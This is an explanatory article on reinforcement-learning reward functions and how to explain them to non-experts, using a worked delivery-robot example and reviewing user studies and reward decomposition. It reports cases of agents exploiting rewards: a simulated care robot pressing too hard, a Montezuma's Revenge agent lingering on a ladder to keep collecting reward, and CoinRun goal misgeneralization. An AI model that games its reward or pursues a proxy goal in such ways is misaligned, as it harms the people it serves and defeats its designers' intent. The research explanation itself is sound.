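# Explaining an AI agent's reward function to people without technical training

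## What a reward function is and why people might need it explained

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called an *agent*, by trial and error. The agent takes actions, receives a number after each one, and over many attempts moves towards behaviour that earns a larger total. The rule that produces those numbers is the reward function. Designers write or otherwise obtain this rule instead of specifying the behaviour step by step, so it is the nearest thing the agent has to a job description. People who share a kitchen, a road or a hospital ward with the agent may well want to know what the function rewards, but they usually can't read the code.

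### A delivery robot and its score

Take a household robot that carries a tray from the kitchen to the study. Its position, its speed, its battery level and the whereabouts of people at a given moment make up the *state*. Turning left or slowing down is an *action*. The robot's rule for choosing an action in each state is its *policy*, and one whole delivery, written out as state, action, state, action and so on, is a *trajectory*. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard formal version: the reward function takes a state and an action and returns a single number for the immediate outcome, and the agent learns a policy that makes the expected total of those numbers as large as possible. (Many systems also count later rewards a little less than earlier ones. The robot here doesn't.)

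Suppose the manufacturer scores the robot on arrival time, battery use, smoothness, noise and closeness to people. Each of these, once somebody has decided how to measure it, is a *feature*, written f, and each gets a *weight*, written w, for how much it counts. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply and add:

R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + w₄f₄ + w₅f₅

This is a *linear* reward function. Because it is a plain sum, scoring every moment and adding up the results gives the same answer as totalling each feature over the whole trajectory and scoring once. There are two ways to the study, a short one through the living room, where someone is on the sofa, and a longer one by the hall. With invented weights and measurements, the scores come out like this:

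| Feature | Weight | Through the living room | By the hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds until arrival | −1 | 20 × −1 = −20 | 32 × −1 = −32 |
| Units of battery used | −2 | 2 × −2 = −4 | 3 × −2 = −6 |
| Jolts (lack of smoothness) | −3 | 3 × −3 = −9 | 1 × −3 = −3 |
| Seconds of loud motor noise | −1 | 4 × −1 = −4 | 6 × −1 = −6 |
| Seconds within a metre of a person | −4 | 5 × −4 = −20 | 0 × −4 = 0 |
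| **Total** | | **−57** | **−47** |

Every weight is negative, so the best delivery is the one whose total is closest to zero. The hall route scores 10 points higher than the living room route, even though it takes 12 seconds longer. If the penalty for closeness were 1 instead of 4, the living room route would total −42 and beat the hall. The choice switches at a penalty of 2. Any penalty above that, whether 3 or 300, leads to the same choice between these two routes, so someone who only watches the robot make this delivery can't tell a small penalty for crowding people from a near-absolute ban.

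The *Q-value* of an action is the total future reward the agent predicts if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. At the kitchen door, the robot has to turn one way or the other. If its predictions are right, turning towards the living room has a Q-value of −57 and turning towards the hall has one of −47. Once an agent has accurate Q-values for the best possible policy, it can act well simply by picking the action with the largest Q-value in each state (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026, *Principles of Robot Autonomy*).

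### What it does and what it is scored on

Saying that an agent turned right "because −47 is bigger than −57" may be true, but it explains almost nothing. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with a racing game in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*. A car that swerves may have done so to get closer to the goal, which earns reward, or to avoid an obstacle and the penalty for crashing. The Q-value, which estimates the total future reward from an action, combines both considerations into one number, so it can't show which one led to the swerve. The problem gets worse as rewards include more parts. The paper cites an agent for the video game Dota 2 whose reward adds up more than ten quantities, including kills, deaths and net worth. Its remedy is to keep the named parts of the reward separate throughout training.

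The delivery robot has the same ambiguity. Suppose a second robot's reward ignores people (weight 0) but subtracts 15 points per jolt. It scores −73 through the living room and −59 by the hall, so it also takes the hall, and for weeks the two robots look identical. Then somebody clears the toys off the living-room floor, and the jolts on that route drop from three to one. The original robot still takes the hall, which scores −47 against −51 for the living room. The second robot now scores −43 through the living room, so it goes that way and drives past the person on the sofa. An owner who had concluded from the earlier deliveries that this robot was keeping its distance from people would have been wrong, and nothing in those deliveries would have suggested it.

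### Where the reward comes from

Some reward functions are written by hand, usually through trial and error. The normal procedure, called *iterative reward design*, is to propose a reward, train a policy on it, look at the behaviour, revise the reward, and repeat. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares recent systems in which a language model proposes and revises the reward. It finds that most of the resulting programs are still weighted sums, and that later rounds mainly adjust the weights. The linear form above is therefore a reasonable simplification. People tune weights in much the same way. In a user study in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), participants set the reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simple game of landing a spacecraft, and 10 of the 11 settled on rewards that give credit along the way instead of only at the end.

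The alternative is to learn the reward function from people. The usual reason, given by Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, is that for many real tasks nobody can write the preferences down accurately. One source of data is demonstrations, such as the owner steering the robot to the study a few dozen times. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, an algorithm looks for a reward function that would make that steering the best thing to do. Gammelli and colleagues contrast this with behaviour cloning, which copies the mapping from states to actions directly without producing a reward function, so there is none to explain.

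Demonstrations rarely identify a single reward function, though. *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the formal problem to Stuart Russell in 1998 and notes that Andrew Ng and Russell showed two years later that the original formulation has degenerate solutions, such as a reward that is constant everywhere. If the robot earns zero whatever it does, every route is optimal, including the one the owner demonstrated. Practical methods need extra assumptions to choose among the candidate rewards, and Ng and Russell introduced the linear form as one such assumption.

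The other common source is comparisons. A person looks at many pairs of trajectories and picks the better one in each, and the algorithm fits a reward function that ranks them the same way. In the Lunar Lander study, an expert judged 148 pairs of video clips. When both clips ended in a safe landing, the expert tended to prefer the more efficient one, such as the faster one. Someone writing a formula could easily forget to include this preference, which is easy to express by choosing a clip.

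A learned reward function is often a neural network, with no list of named features that a person could read. It can also depend on the wrong features. Michaud and colleagues describe a hypothetical car that learns from human drivers. A brake indicator on the dashboard lights up whenever a driver brakes, so the learned function rewards braking when the light is on, even though the light had nothing to do with why the drivers braked.

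### Three things that can come apart

It helps to keep the following separate, since ordinary speech uses "goal" for all of them:

- the *intended objective*, what the designer or user wants;
- the *reward function*, the rule that hands out the numbers;
- the *pursued goal*, what the trained policy turns out to aim for.

An accurate explanation of the reward function doesn't establish that the function matches anyone's intentions or that training produced a policy that follows it.

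The gap between intention and reward is the more familiar of the two. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* includes a simulated care robot meant to scratch a patient's itch. It scored at least 75% on the reward function supplied with the simulator, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of a 300-kilogram load. The paper also describes a test of whether the reward or the training was at fault. On tasks where a simulated humanoid is supposed to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 trained policies passed the 75% mark, and the only two raters, both of them authors, judged all 9 unnatural. The researchers then wrote two policies by hand, without any learning, that hopped along facing backwards or rocked on the spot. These earned comparable scores, so the reward functions themselves allowed unnatural movement.

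Learned reward functions have the same problem. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) revisits a 2018 experiment on the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward function gave credit for reaching the top rung, a promising position. The agent stayed there indefinitely because it could keep collecting reward, whereas finishing the level would have ended the game and the reward.

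A good explanation of the reward would expose the problem in all of these cases, but it might not reveal that an agent has learned to pursue a different goal from the one the reward specifies. The standard example is CoinRun, a platform game in which an agent starts at the left of each level and dodges obstacles on its way to a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents with a very clear reward of 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. During training the coin was always at the far right, and the agents became good at reaching it. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level.

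The reward function here was right, but a perfect explanation of it ("it gets ten points for the coin and nothing for anything else") would have led a user to predict the wrong behaviour. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) distinguishes it from *reward hacking*, in which the agent does well on a reward that differs from the true one. Terms vary, and Langosco and colleagues call the training reward itself the "intended objective", which is clear enough in a game where reward and intention coincide but confusing elsewhere. The researchers inferred "run to the right" from the agent's behaviour, not from its network, and needed further experiments to favour it over the alternative that the agent was heading for the wall at the end.

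*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives a short argument for why training can leave an agent with a mistaken goal, or proxy. Suppose α is the share of training situations in which pursuing the proxy and pursuing the real goal lead to different behaviour. If the total reward in any situation lies between 0 and 1, an agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most α on average. Real training stops before the agent is perfect, when its average score is within some margin ε of the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, some policy that pursues the proxy will count as fully trained.

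Suppose that in 99 of every 100 homes where the delivery robot trains, the people sit in the living room and the hall is empty. "Take the hall" and "keep away from people" then lead to the same behaviour in nearly every home, and a robot that has learned only the first can lose at most 1% of the available score. The theorem shows only that this can happen. Variety in training helps a good deal. Langosco and colleagues greatly improved their results by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. In a replication reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues go further and use an adversary to search for the situations in which the agent falls furthest short. An idealised version of this method provably eliminates the problem, but in their grid-world experiments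 it reduced the problem without always removing it.

### What people would do with an explanation

Although the reward function is only one of three things that matter, there are two reasons to explain it rather than the policy. The first is that objectives may often be simpler than the behaviour that serves them, and the difference should grow as agents become more capable. Michaud and colleagues illustrate this with an example from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a visitor being driven to the airport by a friend through an unfamiliar city can't predict a single turn but can confidently predict where the car will end up. They concede that human objectives are not simple, but think they probably won't get more complicated at the same rate. The second reason is that when a trained agent misbehaves, watching it often doesn't reveal whether the reward was wrong or the training failed,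 and looking at the reward directly helps to decide.

The most obvious use of an explanation is to predict what the agent will do. An owner who knows that a robot loses 4 points for each second it spends near a person and 1 point for each second of delay can work out that it will accept up to four seconds of delay to avoid each second near a person, other things being equal. However, Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, warn that someone may understand every feature and weight and still be unable to turn them into a plan. The prediction will also be less reliable if the goal the agent pursues differs from its reward function.

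A second use is to judge whether the objective is acceptable, which requires no route-planning. Somebody with a sleeping baby may object that loud noise loses only 1 point a second. Somebody else may notice that none of the five features covers spilling the tea. People in the household are well placed to catch such omissions because they live with the result, while somebody else often sets the weights. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) studies this arrangement with 11 practitioners, who chose reward functions to suit somebody else's preferences in a test environment where earlier work had found practitioners struggling with reward design.

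The remaining use is correcting the agent's reward. Sanneman and Shah argue that when an agent is still inferring what a person wants, the person will teach it faster if they can see where its version of the reward is wrong. This is plausible, but their paper leaves the experiment to future work. The delivery robot example suggests why seeing the whole reward matters. If the parents of the sleeping baby raise the noise penalty from 1 to 7, the hall, with its six loud seconds, scores −83 and the living room scores −81. The robot then goes quietly through the living room, but it passes within a metre of anyone on the sofa, so reducing the noise has stopped it from keeping its distance. The CoinRun agent's reward didn't need this kind of change, because the weight on the coin was already right and moving the coins was what helped.

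## Choosing how to state an objective and testing what people understood

The parents of the sleeping baby can object to the robot's noise penalty only if they know about it. The manufacturer could print the five weights, give only their order, summarize the objective in a sentence, group the features under broader names, or let the parents watch the robot make a few deliveries. People can learn quite different things from these methods, even if all of them are accurate.

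### Five statements of one objective

| Form | For the delivery robot | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | It loses 4 points per second near a person, 3 per jolt, 2 per unit of battery, 1 per second of travel, 1 per second of loud noise | What would happen on any particular route |
| Ranking | Closeness to people has the largest penalty, then jolts, then battery; time and noise tie for last | How much of one thing the robot will trade for another |
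| Words | It brings the tray quickly but keeps its distance from people | Three of the features and all of the numbers |
| Groups | It weighs comfort against efficiency | Differences within a group |
| Behaviour | A video of the robot taking the hall | Why it took the hall |

Only the list of weights gives the whole reward function. To use it, an owner also needs measurements that aren't in the list, such as how many jolts the living-room floor will cause.

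A ranking by weight leaves out the arithmetic, but its order depends on the units. If the manufacturer counted travel time in minutes instead of seconds, the weight on time would be −60 instead of −1 and time would top the ranking, yet the robot would make the same deliveries. The factor with the largest weight also doesn't necessarily matter most on a given route. Closeness has the largest weight, but on the hall route the robot loses 32 of its 47 points to travel time and none to closeness.

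Describing the objective in a sentence of ordinary words suits people who will never calculate the reward themselves. But the sentence doesn't show how much of one feature makes up for a loss in another, and whoever writes it decides which features to leave out.

Researchers call a grouping of related features an *abstraction*. If the manufacturer groups closeness, jolts and noise under "comfort", and time and battery under "efficiency", the owner has two things to remember instead of five. But the parents of the baby need to know that a second of noise is penalized a quarter as much as a second of closeness, and the "comfort" label leaves that out. A separate heading for noise would serve them better, but it would be unnecessary detail in most other homes.

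Watching the robot shows people how the weights combine to shape its behaviour in a real house. But one delivery fits many reward functions, as the two robots that both took the hall showed, so choosing informative deliveries is a research problem of its own. A real robot also can't safely act out the behaviour its reward penalises. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a study in which people judged a robot's possible movements, used simulated clips for this reason. On a real robot, a safety filter would have let through only acceptable behaviour, and the paper notes that reward models fitted to such data overrate behaviour people reject. People who watched a filtered robot would presumably make a similar mistake.

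### Questions with right answers

People can feel they have understood an objective when they haven't, so researchers set them questions. The plainest is about the weights: "Put these five penalties in order, largest first." Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, mark such an answer pair by pair. Five features make ten pairs, and for each pair the participant's order either agrees with the true one or doesn't. The *feature ranking* score is

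FR = |W_H ∩ W_GT| / |W_H ∪ W_GT|

Here W_H is the participant's set of comparisons and W_GT is the correct set. The score is the number of comparisons found in both sets divided by the number found in either. Somebody who swaps jolts and battery but gets everything else right, including the tie between time and noise, has nine comparisons in common with the correct set. The two sets contain eleven different comparisons, so the score is 9/11, or about 0.82. Asking for the point values ("How many points does the agent lose for a jolt?") is a stricter test and depends more on memory.

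Another kind of question gives the participant measurements for two trajectories to compare: "One delivery takes 20 seconds, 5 of them near a person. The other takes 32 seconds and never goes near anyone. Here are the jolts, noise and battery for each. Which scores higher?" The participant has to use the weights and do some addition, but doesn't have to plan a route.

A prediction question takes the measurements away again: "Somebody has cleared the toys off the living-room floor, and there is a person on the sofa. Which way will the robot turn?" The answer is still the hall, but now the participant has to think of the routes and imagine what would happen on each. Sanneman and colleagues use a demanding version called *best demonstration*, in which the participant draws the route that would earn the most. The score is

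BD = 1 − [R(ξ\*) − R(ξ_H)] / [R(ξ\*) − R(ξ⁻)]

where ξ\* is the best possible route, ξ_H the participant's and ξ⁻ the worst possible, and R gives the true reward of each. Suppose the toys are still on the floor and the worst delivery anyone could devise scores −147. A participant who sends the robot through the living room gets 1 − 10/100 = 0.9. That is a very respectable mark for picking the wrong one of two routes.

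An open question ("What is this robot trying to do?") can reveal that a participant has made up a feature, such as a reward for keeping off the rug. A list of options would give the real features away. But somebody has to grade the answers to an open question. A person could also do well on all of these questions without noticing that the objective is wrong, so checking whether people notice requires a different kind of test.

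### Passing one test and failing another

Ana and Ben are imaginary participants. Ana is thinking of the second robot's reward function, which deducts 15 points per jolt and none for closeness. Ben ranks the weights correctly but thinks the penalties are nearly equal: 1.3 for closeness, 1.2 for jolts, 1.1 for battery, and 1 each for time and noise.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Feature ranking | 0.43 | 1.00 |
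| Route drawn | Hall (right) | Living room (wrong) |
| Best demonstration | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Alignment of weights | 0.60 | 0.93 |

Ana predicts this delivery correctly although she has missed the largest penalty. Ben could recite the ranking and would still expect the robot to drive past the sofa. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues found a similar mismatch in real participants. People who received a combination of two explanations, one of them reward bars (charts of how each reward component contributes to a decision), described an agent better, but in some situations they predicted its next action worse than everyone else did.

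The last row of the table comes from robotics. To test an algorithm that learns people's reward functions, researchers simulate a user whose weights they know and measure how close the algorithm gets. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, reviewed the measures in use and found that most belong to one of two classes. Some compare the weights. *Alignment*, for instance, is the cosine of the angle between the learned weights w′ and the true ones, and equals 1 when both point in the same direction:

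α = (w′ · w_user) / (‖w′‖ ‖w_user‖)

Other measures ignore the weights, plan a trajectory with the learned reward function and check how much reward the user's true function gives it.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora show how comparing weights and comparing path scores can both mislead. In their example, a robot has to drive a short, smooth path for a user who weights both qualities at 0.5. Estimate A puts the weights at 0.4 and 0.6, and estimate B at 0.6 and 0.4, so both have an alignment of 0.98. On one path-planning problem, the best possible score is −5.84. A's path gets −5.92 and B's gets −6.36, so A looks clearly better. With a different destination, B's path gets the best possible score, −3.39, while A's gets −3.56.

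This happens because a planner's output can change abruptly. Most small changes to the weights have no effect, but one more can send the robot round the other side of an obstacle, much as the delivery robot switches routes when the closeness penalty passes 2. Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that whenever alignment is below 1, there is no limit on how much reward can be lost, and that near-perfect behaviour in one setting guarantees nothing about behaviour in another. Worst cases may not be typical, so they also ran simulations with 1,000 pairings of a user and a planning problem. Across navigation, driving and drink-serving tasks, the average correlation between alignment and collected reward was only 0.41 to 0.45, with individual cases ranging from −0.39 to 0.96.

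These simulations had no human participants, and people's misunderstandings are unlikely to be distributed like random weights. Still, Ana and Ben are in the same position as estimates A and B. A quiz for people should probably cover both weights and routes, and the routes should come from more than one house.

Human data support the division between the two kinds of test. Sanneman's doctoral thesis, *Transparent Value Alignment* (2023), proposed four measures of *reward alignment*, the match between a person's reward function and an agent's. The measures can be used to assess an agent that has been learning from a person, or a person who has just had an agent's reward explained. Sanneman tried them on human participants and applied factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of scores that rise and fall together. She found two groups, *feature alignment*, which is about the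 features and weights, and *policy alignment*, which is about the behaviour that follows from them. Feature ranking belongs to the feature group and best demonstration to the policy group.

The policy tests were less closely related to their group than the feature tests were to theirs. Sanneman and colleagues attribute this to the extra work of turning a reward function into a plan. Someone who understood the explanation can therefore still score low on drawing routes because they plan poorly.

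### What understanding costs in effort

An explanation also takes effort to understand. *Workload* here means the mental resources a task demands relative to those a person has available. A list of five reward weights may be easy to read at the kitchen table but too much for someone holding a crying baby. Researchers usually measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire participants fill in after a task. Its six scales are mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, how well the person thinks they did, effort, and frustration. NASA-TLX records only what people report about themselves, and studies scale and total it differently, so its scores mean little outside the study that produced them.

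Sanneman and Shah used such measures to compare many types of explanation in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), varying the number of features in the reward function. As the number of features increased, workload rose and understanding fell. Giving people the reward information directly was effective for both simple and complex functions, but giving them all or nearly all of it was associated with higher workload. Abstractions supported understanding better than any other type of explanation except direct information. When the reward function was complex, they were also associated with lower workload and better participant ratings.

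Showing every weight therefore makes sense for a robot with only five. Grouping them makes more sense when the list is longer or people have something else to do while they read it. In the thesis, Sanneman also varied how many tasks participants had to do at once and how many robots shared the work. Complete information again took people effort to process, and abstractions were again a promising compromise, but the groups had to suit the domain, the context and the user. Participants also gave better ratings to scenarios with more robots. Sanneman suggests that many robots with simple, separate plans may be easier to follow than a few with complicated ones.

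A newer experiment supports the finding about direct information, at least for small tasks. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) compared reward functions with goals, which are lists of facts that should be true at the end ("the suitcase is at the desk"). The reward functions were tables of points, such as 50 points for ending the task while holding the suitcase. They recruited 30 people online, 21 of whom had never taken a course in AI. Fifteen participants saw a goal or a reward table and chose which of three videos showed the behaviour that would follow. They were right 93% of the time with goals and 91% with rewards, compared with 33% for guessing. Workload was also similar, at 6.3 for goals and 7.0 for rewards on a scale from 0 to 20. Yet 80% of them called the reward version more challenging, so their impressions were a poor guide to their accuracy.

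The other 15 participants did the reverse task, watching a behaviour and writing a goal or a reward table that would produce it. Only 47% of their reward tables worked, and only 18% of their goals did, because people kept including things in the goals that were true only along the way. After the researchers added animations showing which facts became false, 67% of reward tables and 73% of goals worked in a follow-up with five people. In the main study, writing rewards took about 1.8 times as long as writing goals and had a higher workload (12.7 against 9.4).

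Different people did the two tasks, so the results don't show how many people who recognised the right behaviour could also have written the table. The gap between 91% and 47% suggests that choosing among three videos is an easy test. Rani and colleagues call their results preliminary because every task was small, with six or seven facts and four or five actions, and involved no chance events.

Even the 11 trained practitioners in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* found bare reward functions hard to interpret, and 64% of them liked working from the functions alone least. Their average workload was 3.19 with the functions alone and 1.96 when they also saw a score for how well each function's ranking of trajectories agreed with the ranking they were supposed to match. Showing people behaviour may be easier on them than describing it. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), workload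 tended to be lower when a robot acted out its plan than when it explained which part of a task it didn't understand, but this was only a trend, and workload was low throughout the study.

### Compressing a reward function

The groups in the 2022 experiment were hand-made. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah wanted a method that would produce them automatically, at whatever level of detail a user could manage, and they borrowed one from information theory called the *information bottleneck*. It squeezes a detailed description X through a coarser one, Z, while keeping what is useful for predicting something else, Y. In their study X is an item's features, such as the position of a square on a grid, Y is its reward, and Z is the group that contains it. The method chooses groups so as to

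maximise I(Y;Z) − β · I(X;Z)

I(X;Z), the *complexity*, is the number of bits that knowing a square's group gives about which square it is. This is 0 bits if all 16 squares are in one group, 1 bit if they are in two groups of eight, and 4 bits if each square is its own group. I(Y;Z), the *informativeness*, is the number of bits that the group gives about the reward. The number β sets how heavily the method penalizes complexity. As β goes up, the method merges more squares, giving priority to those with similar rewards.

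Bits don't distinguish a near miss from a wild one, so for their experiments the researchers measured *distortion* instead of informativeness. This is the mean squared error left when somebody who knows only the group makes the best possible guess at the reward:

D = (1/n) Σ (guess − true reward)²

Suppose four floor squares are worth 1.0, 0.8, −0.6 and −1.0. If the two good squares are grouped together and the two bad ones together, the best guesses for the groups are 0.9 and −0.8, and the distortion is 0.025. If each good square is grouped with a bad one, the best guesses are 0.2 and −0.1, and the distortion is 0.725. Both versions have a complexity of 1 bit because each has two equal groups, but the mixed groups are close to useless for guessing a square's value.

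The experiments used this difference to vary complexity and distortion separately. In one task, participants found a path across a 5-by-5 grid whose squares carried rewards. In one version the reward fell steadily with distance from the best square, and in the other it was random. In another task, participants collected coloured samples whose value depended on their amount of blue, either smoothly or in steps. The explanations were heat maps with one to eight regions. Some maps followed the true reward, and others followed an irrelevant feature, such as a square's column, which produced vertical strips.

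Each participant saw two explanations and, after each, ranked items by reward, drew a best path and filled in the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire. Fifty-one people completed the grid survey and 47 completed the colour survey. The analysis excluded six people from the grid survey and two from the colour survey because they failed attention checks or gave incomplete answers. The table gives rank correlations, where −1 would mean one quantity always falls as the other rises.

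| | Distortion and feature ranking | Distortion and best demonstration | Complexity and workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, steady reward | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Grid, random reward | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Colours, smooth reward | −0.47 | not significant | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Colours, stepped reward | −0.40 | not significant | 0.18 (not significant) |

Less distortion was associated with better ranking in all four cases. The evidence linking complexity to workload is weaker. Only the random grid showed a significant correlation on its own, but complexity was associated with higher workload in both tasks when the researchers pooled each task's two versions and accounted for some people reporting higher workload than others. The test itself probably contributed to the figure of −0.97. A heat map that closely follows the reward already ranks the squares, so participants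 may have needed to do little more than read the ranking off it.

Drawing a path was harder, and in the colour task the quality of the explanation made no reliable difference to how well people did it. Sanneman and colleagues suggest this was because some people found the best path by luck even with a useless map, and because the map was separate from the board they planned on. On the grid, the regions lay directly over the squares to be crossed, whereas people in the colour task had to look up each colour's value and apply it to the board. The fitted workload at zero complexity was also nearly twice as high in the colour task (156 against 80), which suggests that the task was tiring even without the work added by the explanation.

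To use the method, a designer could decide how much workload is acceptable, find the matching complexity, and minimise distortion at that complexity. This requires the true reward function, and the exact version of the algorithm is considerably slower in larger domains. Choosing the right groups seems to be the safer part of this advice, because a map of vertical strips takes effort to read and conveys almost nothing about the reward.

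### Telling people only the part they are missing

An explanation can also be short because it leaves out what the listener already knows. Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes (2019), in *Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning*, built a robot that tries to work out which part of a shared task's reward its human partner has missed. The method assumes that people plan sensibly, so the robot attributes a partner's poor actions to an incomplete understanding of the reward function.

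In one example, a grid has 10 points in the top left corner and 100 in the top right. Someone who walks left probably doesn't know about the 100. To infer this, the robot prepares a policy for every combination of reward components a person might know about, and calculates how likely the person's moves would be under each. It picks the most plausible combination and simulates where the person is heading. It then adds the missing components one at a time, reruns the simulation, and picks the single addition that would raise the total reward most. It speaks up only if the expected benefit outweighs the downside of interrupting. The message follows a template: if you do this, you will fail the task at that point, because of this part of the reward.

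Tabrez and colleagues tested the robot with 26 university participants, all with backgrounds in science and technology. Each participant worked alongside a robot arm to fill a 6-by-6 board with coloured blocks. No row could contain the same colour twice, and blocks of the same colour could not touch, even diagonally. When a participant was about to make the puzzle unsolvable, the robot interrupted. In one condition it only warned that the move would lead to failure, and in the other it also named the rule the move would eventually break. A third group made no such mistake, so the robot did not interrupt them.

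When the robot gave only a warning, 8 of 10 games ended in failure, compared with 2 of 10 when it also gave the reason. The researchers hadn't planned to compare failures, but the gap is large for such small groups (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.02). Participants also rated the robot that gave reasons as more helpful than the one that only warned, but they didn't rate it as significantly more intelligent. In their comments, participants who got only the warning said they ignored it because the move looked legal and the robot gave no reason.

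This is good evidence that giving reasons makes people heed a warning, but weaker evidence that the robot corrected anyone's understanding of the reward, since no test measured that. Participants had learned both rules and practised on test puzzles beforehand, so they presumably knew what the game penalised but failed to see where a move would lead. The method instead assumes that people plan well but don't know part of the reward. The robot would therefore mistake a participant like Ben, who knows every rule but misjudges the consequences, for someone who had never heard of one of the rules.

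Tabrez and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the approach. The robot must already have the true reward function. The number of combinations doubles with each component, so the delivery robot's five components would need 32 policies, and twenty would need more than a million. The robot also looks only for components missing from the person's understanding. If the owner wrongly believes that the delivery robot earns points for keeping off the rug, none of the 32 policies reflects that belief, and the robot has no message to correct it.

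## Splitting a reward into named parts and using them to explain a decision

The coaching robot could name the rule a move would break because its designers had split its reward into separate parts. These parts can also help explain an agent's own choices. An owner who asks why the delivery robot took one route instead of another can learn how the two compare on time, noise and closeness to people. Researchers call splitting a reward this way *reward decomposition*, and each named part is a *reward component*.

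### Choosing the parts

The components have to add up to the whole reward:

R(s, a) = Σ R_c(s, a)

Here s is the state, a is the action, and the sum runs over the components c. The delivery robot's reward is already a sum of five terms, so each weighted feature can be a component. A component can also have a much more complicated formula, as long as the components add up to the total reward and users would recognise the component's name.

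The designer normally makes the split before training, so that the agent can receive each component's reward separately. Erwig, Fern and colleagues, in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition* (2018), suggested that programmers label each reward in the code that issues it. In their example, an agent has up to 100 steps to collect fruit on a grid. Lightning strikes at random, and a hit ends the game. The code that awards 2 points for a piece of fruit also records where the fruit was, and the code that deducts 1 point for a lightning strike labels the deduction as lightning. This gives nine components, one for each fruit location and one for lightning.

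Labelling rewards this way probably isn't much extra work, since anyone writing a reward function already has to think about when it should give a reward. But labels that come naturally to a programmer may not suit anyone else. "Fruit at row 3, column 7" helps a programmer find a bug, but a stranger would learn very little from it about what the agent is trying to do.

### Predicting each part separately

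Turning towards the living room costs the robot nothing at the moment it turns. The penalties come later, so explaining the turn requires a forecast for each component. This forecast is the *component Q-value*, Q_c(s, a), the share of the Q-value that comes from component c alone. Component Q-values add up just as the rewards do:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

For the turn into the hall, they are the five scores worked out earlier, which range from −32 for time to 0 for closeness and add up to −47. A bar chart of these scores is called a set of *reward bars*.

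The agent improves its forecasts after every step of training. Suppose it takes action a in state s, receives r_c from component c and arrives in state s′. It then moves Q_c(s, a) a little way towards

r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a′)

where γ is a number, usually just under 1, that makes later rewards count for less. (For the delivery robot it is exactly 1.) The formula also needs a next action, a′. Juozapaitis and colleagues compare three algorithms that differ only in how they choose it:

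- *Hybrid Reward Architecture* (HRA), which Harm van Seijen and colleagues introduced in 2017 to speed up learning, uses the action that is best for component c alone.
- *Decomposed SARSA*, which comes from work by Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars in 2003, uses the action the agent really takes next during training, even if it is a random one taken to explore.
- *Decomposed reward Q-learning* (drQ), which Juozapaitis and colleagues adapted from a 2004 algorithm for teams of agents, uses the action with the highest total across all the components.

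The choice makes a real difference to the bars. Suppose the delivery robot is in the kitchen, about to roll to the door and pick a route. During training it explores by taking the worse route, through the living room, one time in ten. Leaving out the cost of reaching the door, the forecasts eventually settle at these values:

| Component | HRA | Decomposed SARSA | drQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | −20 | −30.8 | −32 |
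| Battery | −4 | −5.8 | −6 |
| Jolts | −3 | −3.6 | −3 |
| Noise | −4 | −5.8 | −6 |
| Closeness to people | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| **Total** | **−31** | **−48** | **−47** |

Only the drQ column describes the delivery the robot will make. HRA takes its figure for time from the living room and its figure for closeness from the hall. No route offers both, and the total is 16 points better than the robot can achieve. Decomposed SARSA gives an accurate average for the robot in training, including its wrong turns. If the manufacturer switches exploration off before selling the robot, the owner will see a 2-point penalty for closeness that the robot never incurs on this delivery. Exploring less during training doesn't solve this, because an explanation has to compare the chosen action with rejected ones, and the agent needs to try those to learn their value.

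Juozapaitis and colleagues prove in general that, with probability 1, drQ's estimates converge to the correct component Q-values of the policy that is best for the total reward, for every component, state and action. The theorem covers the table-based version, which stores a separate estimate for every state and action. The agent must also keep trying every action in every state indefinitely, and its learning rate must shrink at a pace where the rates add up to infinity but their squares have a finite sum.

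The usual proof for Q-learning covers the total but not the components, because it requires each update to shrink the error by at least a fixed proportion on average. Early in training, drQ's component updates don't appear to do this. Juozapaitis and colleagues show that the component updates meet this requirement after a finite number of steps. They also build a neural-network version of drQ, which any robot with a camera would need, but the theorem doesn't cover that version.

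### The gold that never arrives

To measure how inaccurate the bars can be, the researchers used a grid small enough that they could compute the true values. Its cells contain cliffs, gold, a monster and treasure chests. Gold is worth 10 points, the better chest is worth 15, and a cliff deducts 10. Reaching a cliff, the monster or a chest ends the episode. The network versions of drQ and decomposed SARSA both learned the best route, and their component Q-values were very close to the true values. HRA did not learn the route, and its component Q-values stayed far from the true values.

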